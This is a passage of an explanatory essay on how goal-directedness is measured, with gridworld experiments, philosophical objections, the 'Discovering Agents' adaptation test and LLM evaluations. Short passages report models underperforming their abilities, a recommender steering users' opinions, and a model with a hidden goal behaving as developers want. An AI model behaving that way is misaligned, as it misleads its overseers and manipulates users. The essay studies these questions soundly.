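MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a 4 by 10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top edge. At each step there is a 30 per cent chance that wind pushes it up an extra square. It gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

In one experiment they enlarged the goal to two, three and four squares. For each version, they measured the best policy's goal-directedness towards the actual reward, then used a neural network to search for the utility function over states that gave the highest score. The scores are in *nats*, units based on natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

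| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Average best score found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that the score for the actual reward falls as the task gets easier, except for a slight rise from three goal squares to four. A larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The search scores stay high because the best policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the actual reward does. With one goal square, the search scored lower than the actual reward. The search can get stuck on an inferior function, so its result is only a lower limit.

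In another experiment they made the policy choose at random some of the time. With 10 per cent random choices, the score for the actual reward was only 2.4 and the search score was 26.1. With 50 per cent, they were 0.2 and 2.9. The fall from 37.8 to 2.4 seems far too steep for a policy that still chooses well nine times out of ten. This is probably because the policies in the formula rarely make mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas a random move beside a cliff often loses a lot. Orseau and colleagues' agents make all mistakes equally often, so they would probably fit this behaviour better. The result therefore depends on the mistakes an agent is assumed to make, as well as on its goal.

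The measure also can't separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a final outcome only through some intermediate state, the score towards the intermediate state is at least as high as the score towards the outcome. An agent pursuing a goal for next week will therefore look at least as goal-directed towards whatever it must first bring about tomorrow.

### What a ball or a bottle cap could have done

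Anyone scoring a ball or a bottle cap must first specify what it could have done. If SLOPE could have moved the marker left or right at each step, moving it from cell 1 to cell 8 in seven steps scores 7 bits towards the goal "be on cell 8". If it could also have left the marker where it was, the score is 11.1 bits. If only one move was possible at each step, the score is 0 because there was no choice to predict. Similarly, the bottle cap scores 1 bit for keeping water in if it could have come off, and 0 if it couldn't. The formula doesn't determine which of these descriptions is right, and its baseline is random choice, which a simple mechanism can easily beat.

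Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise this kind of objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They replace the mouse with a stone, which can't move, so its random behaviour is indistinguishable from the best possible pursuit of cheese. In another example, they replace the cheese with a black hole, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero when a system's choices can't affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This is true, but a zero means only that the behaviour provides no evidence of a goal, which seems right for both the stone and the mouse.

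Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Experiments can separate some of these goals, but someone has to think of each distinction first. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and is not an objective property of the system.

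### Would it adapt?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) had already defined an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. This test excludes systems that succeed by accident. Their example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

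They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of moving the way it chose and otherwise slips the opposite way. Choosing right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time and choosing left 30 per cent. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips, choosing left becomes better, and a mouse that knows about the change and wants the cheese will switch.

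The experimenter can also learn what the mouse wants for its own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse will stop adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' score can't distinguish means from ends in this way. The experimenter must also check that the mouse stops adapting when its choice has no effects at all, because otherwise something other than the consequences of that choice is changing its behaviour.

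Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat as an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But they count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Similarly, they say that most systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents only when considered together with their training process, since training would adapt to a changed environment but the finished policy generally would not. A policy might still count as an agent by itself if it can notice the change from its observations and respond to it.

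An ordinary bottle cap and SLOPE both fail the test, as the rock does. If somebody reverses the controls so that pushing right moves the marker left, SLOPE keeps pushing right and the marker ends up on cell 1. However, the test requires that the system can become aware of the change. The deluded agent, which was certain its buttons were swapped, would also fail to adapt, even though it wanted something.

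Kenton and colleagues apply the test to content recommendation systems. An earlier proposal was to reward such a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, to remove its incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the model is built from past data about users, a change in how people respond to recommendations changes the model and therefore what the system learns to recommend. By this test, the system may still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

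The test still depends on how somebody describes the system. If the description leaves out an agent's ultimate goal, Kenton and colleagues' method may treat a means to that goal as the goal itself. MacDermott and colleagues object that the method requires somebody to label certain variables as the mechanisms behind others, and that whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on whether those labels are included. The method also gives only a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott and colleagues concede that their own score covers only the situations a system meets, and suggest calculating it after deliberate changes to the environment.

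### Language models

A system can fail at a task because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it isn't able to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these by defining goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result).

A model that does as well as it can scores 1, even if its result is poor. The researchers estimated what each model could do by testing it separately on the parts of a task. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but measurements were typically off by about 10 per cent, so a careful builder would measure each block repeatedly.

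Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor arrangement without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Newer models have replaced these, so the scores are now mainly of interest as a trial of the method.

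The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score captures something more general than skill at one puzzle. But the method assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. It also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal very well, such as giving the short answers its training rewarded.

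Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that adjusting for ability could resolve their stone example. The same adjustment would make the bottle cap problem worse. If a cap can only stay on, its actual result is also the best its abilities allow, so it scores a perfect 1 as long as a cap that came off at random would do worse. The formula is useful for measuring how fully a known agent pursues a known goal, but not for determining whether something is an agent.

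*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines several of these ideas. The researchers first tested a language-model agent's abilities, then changed its environment and gave it tasks with more than one goal. Its performance held up when they transformed a task without making it harder, as it would if the agent were pursuing the goal. But irrelevant features that resembled a goal also affected its behaviour. The researchers examined the agent's internal representations as well, because a system with a different goal might behave as its developers want while doing so serves that goal.
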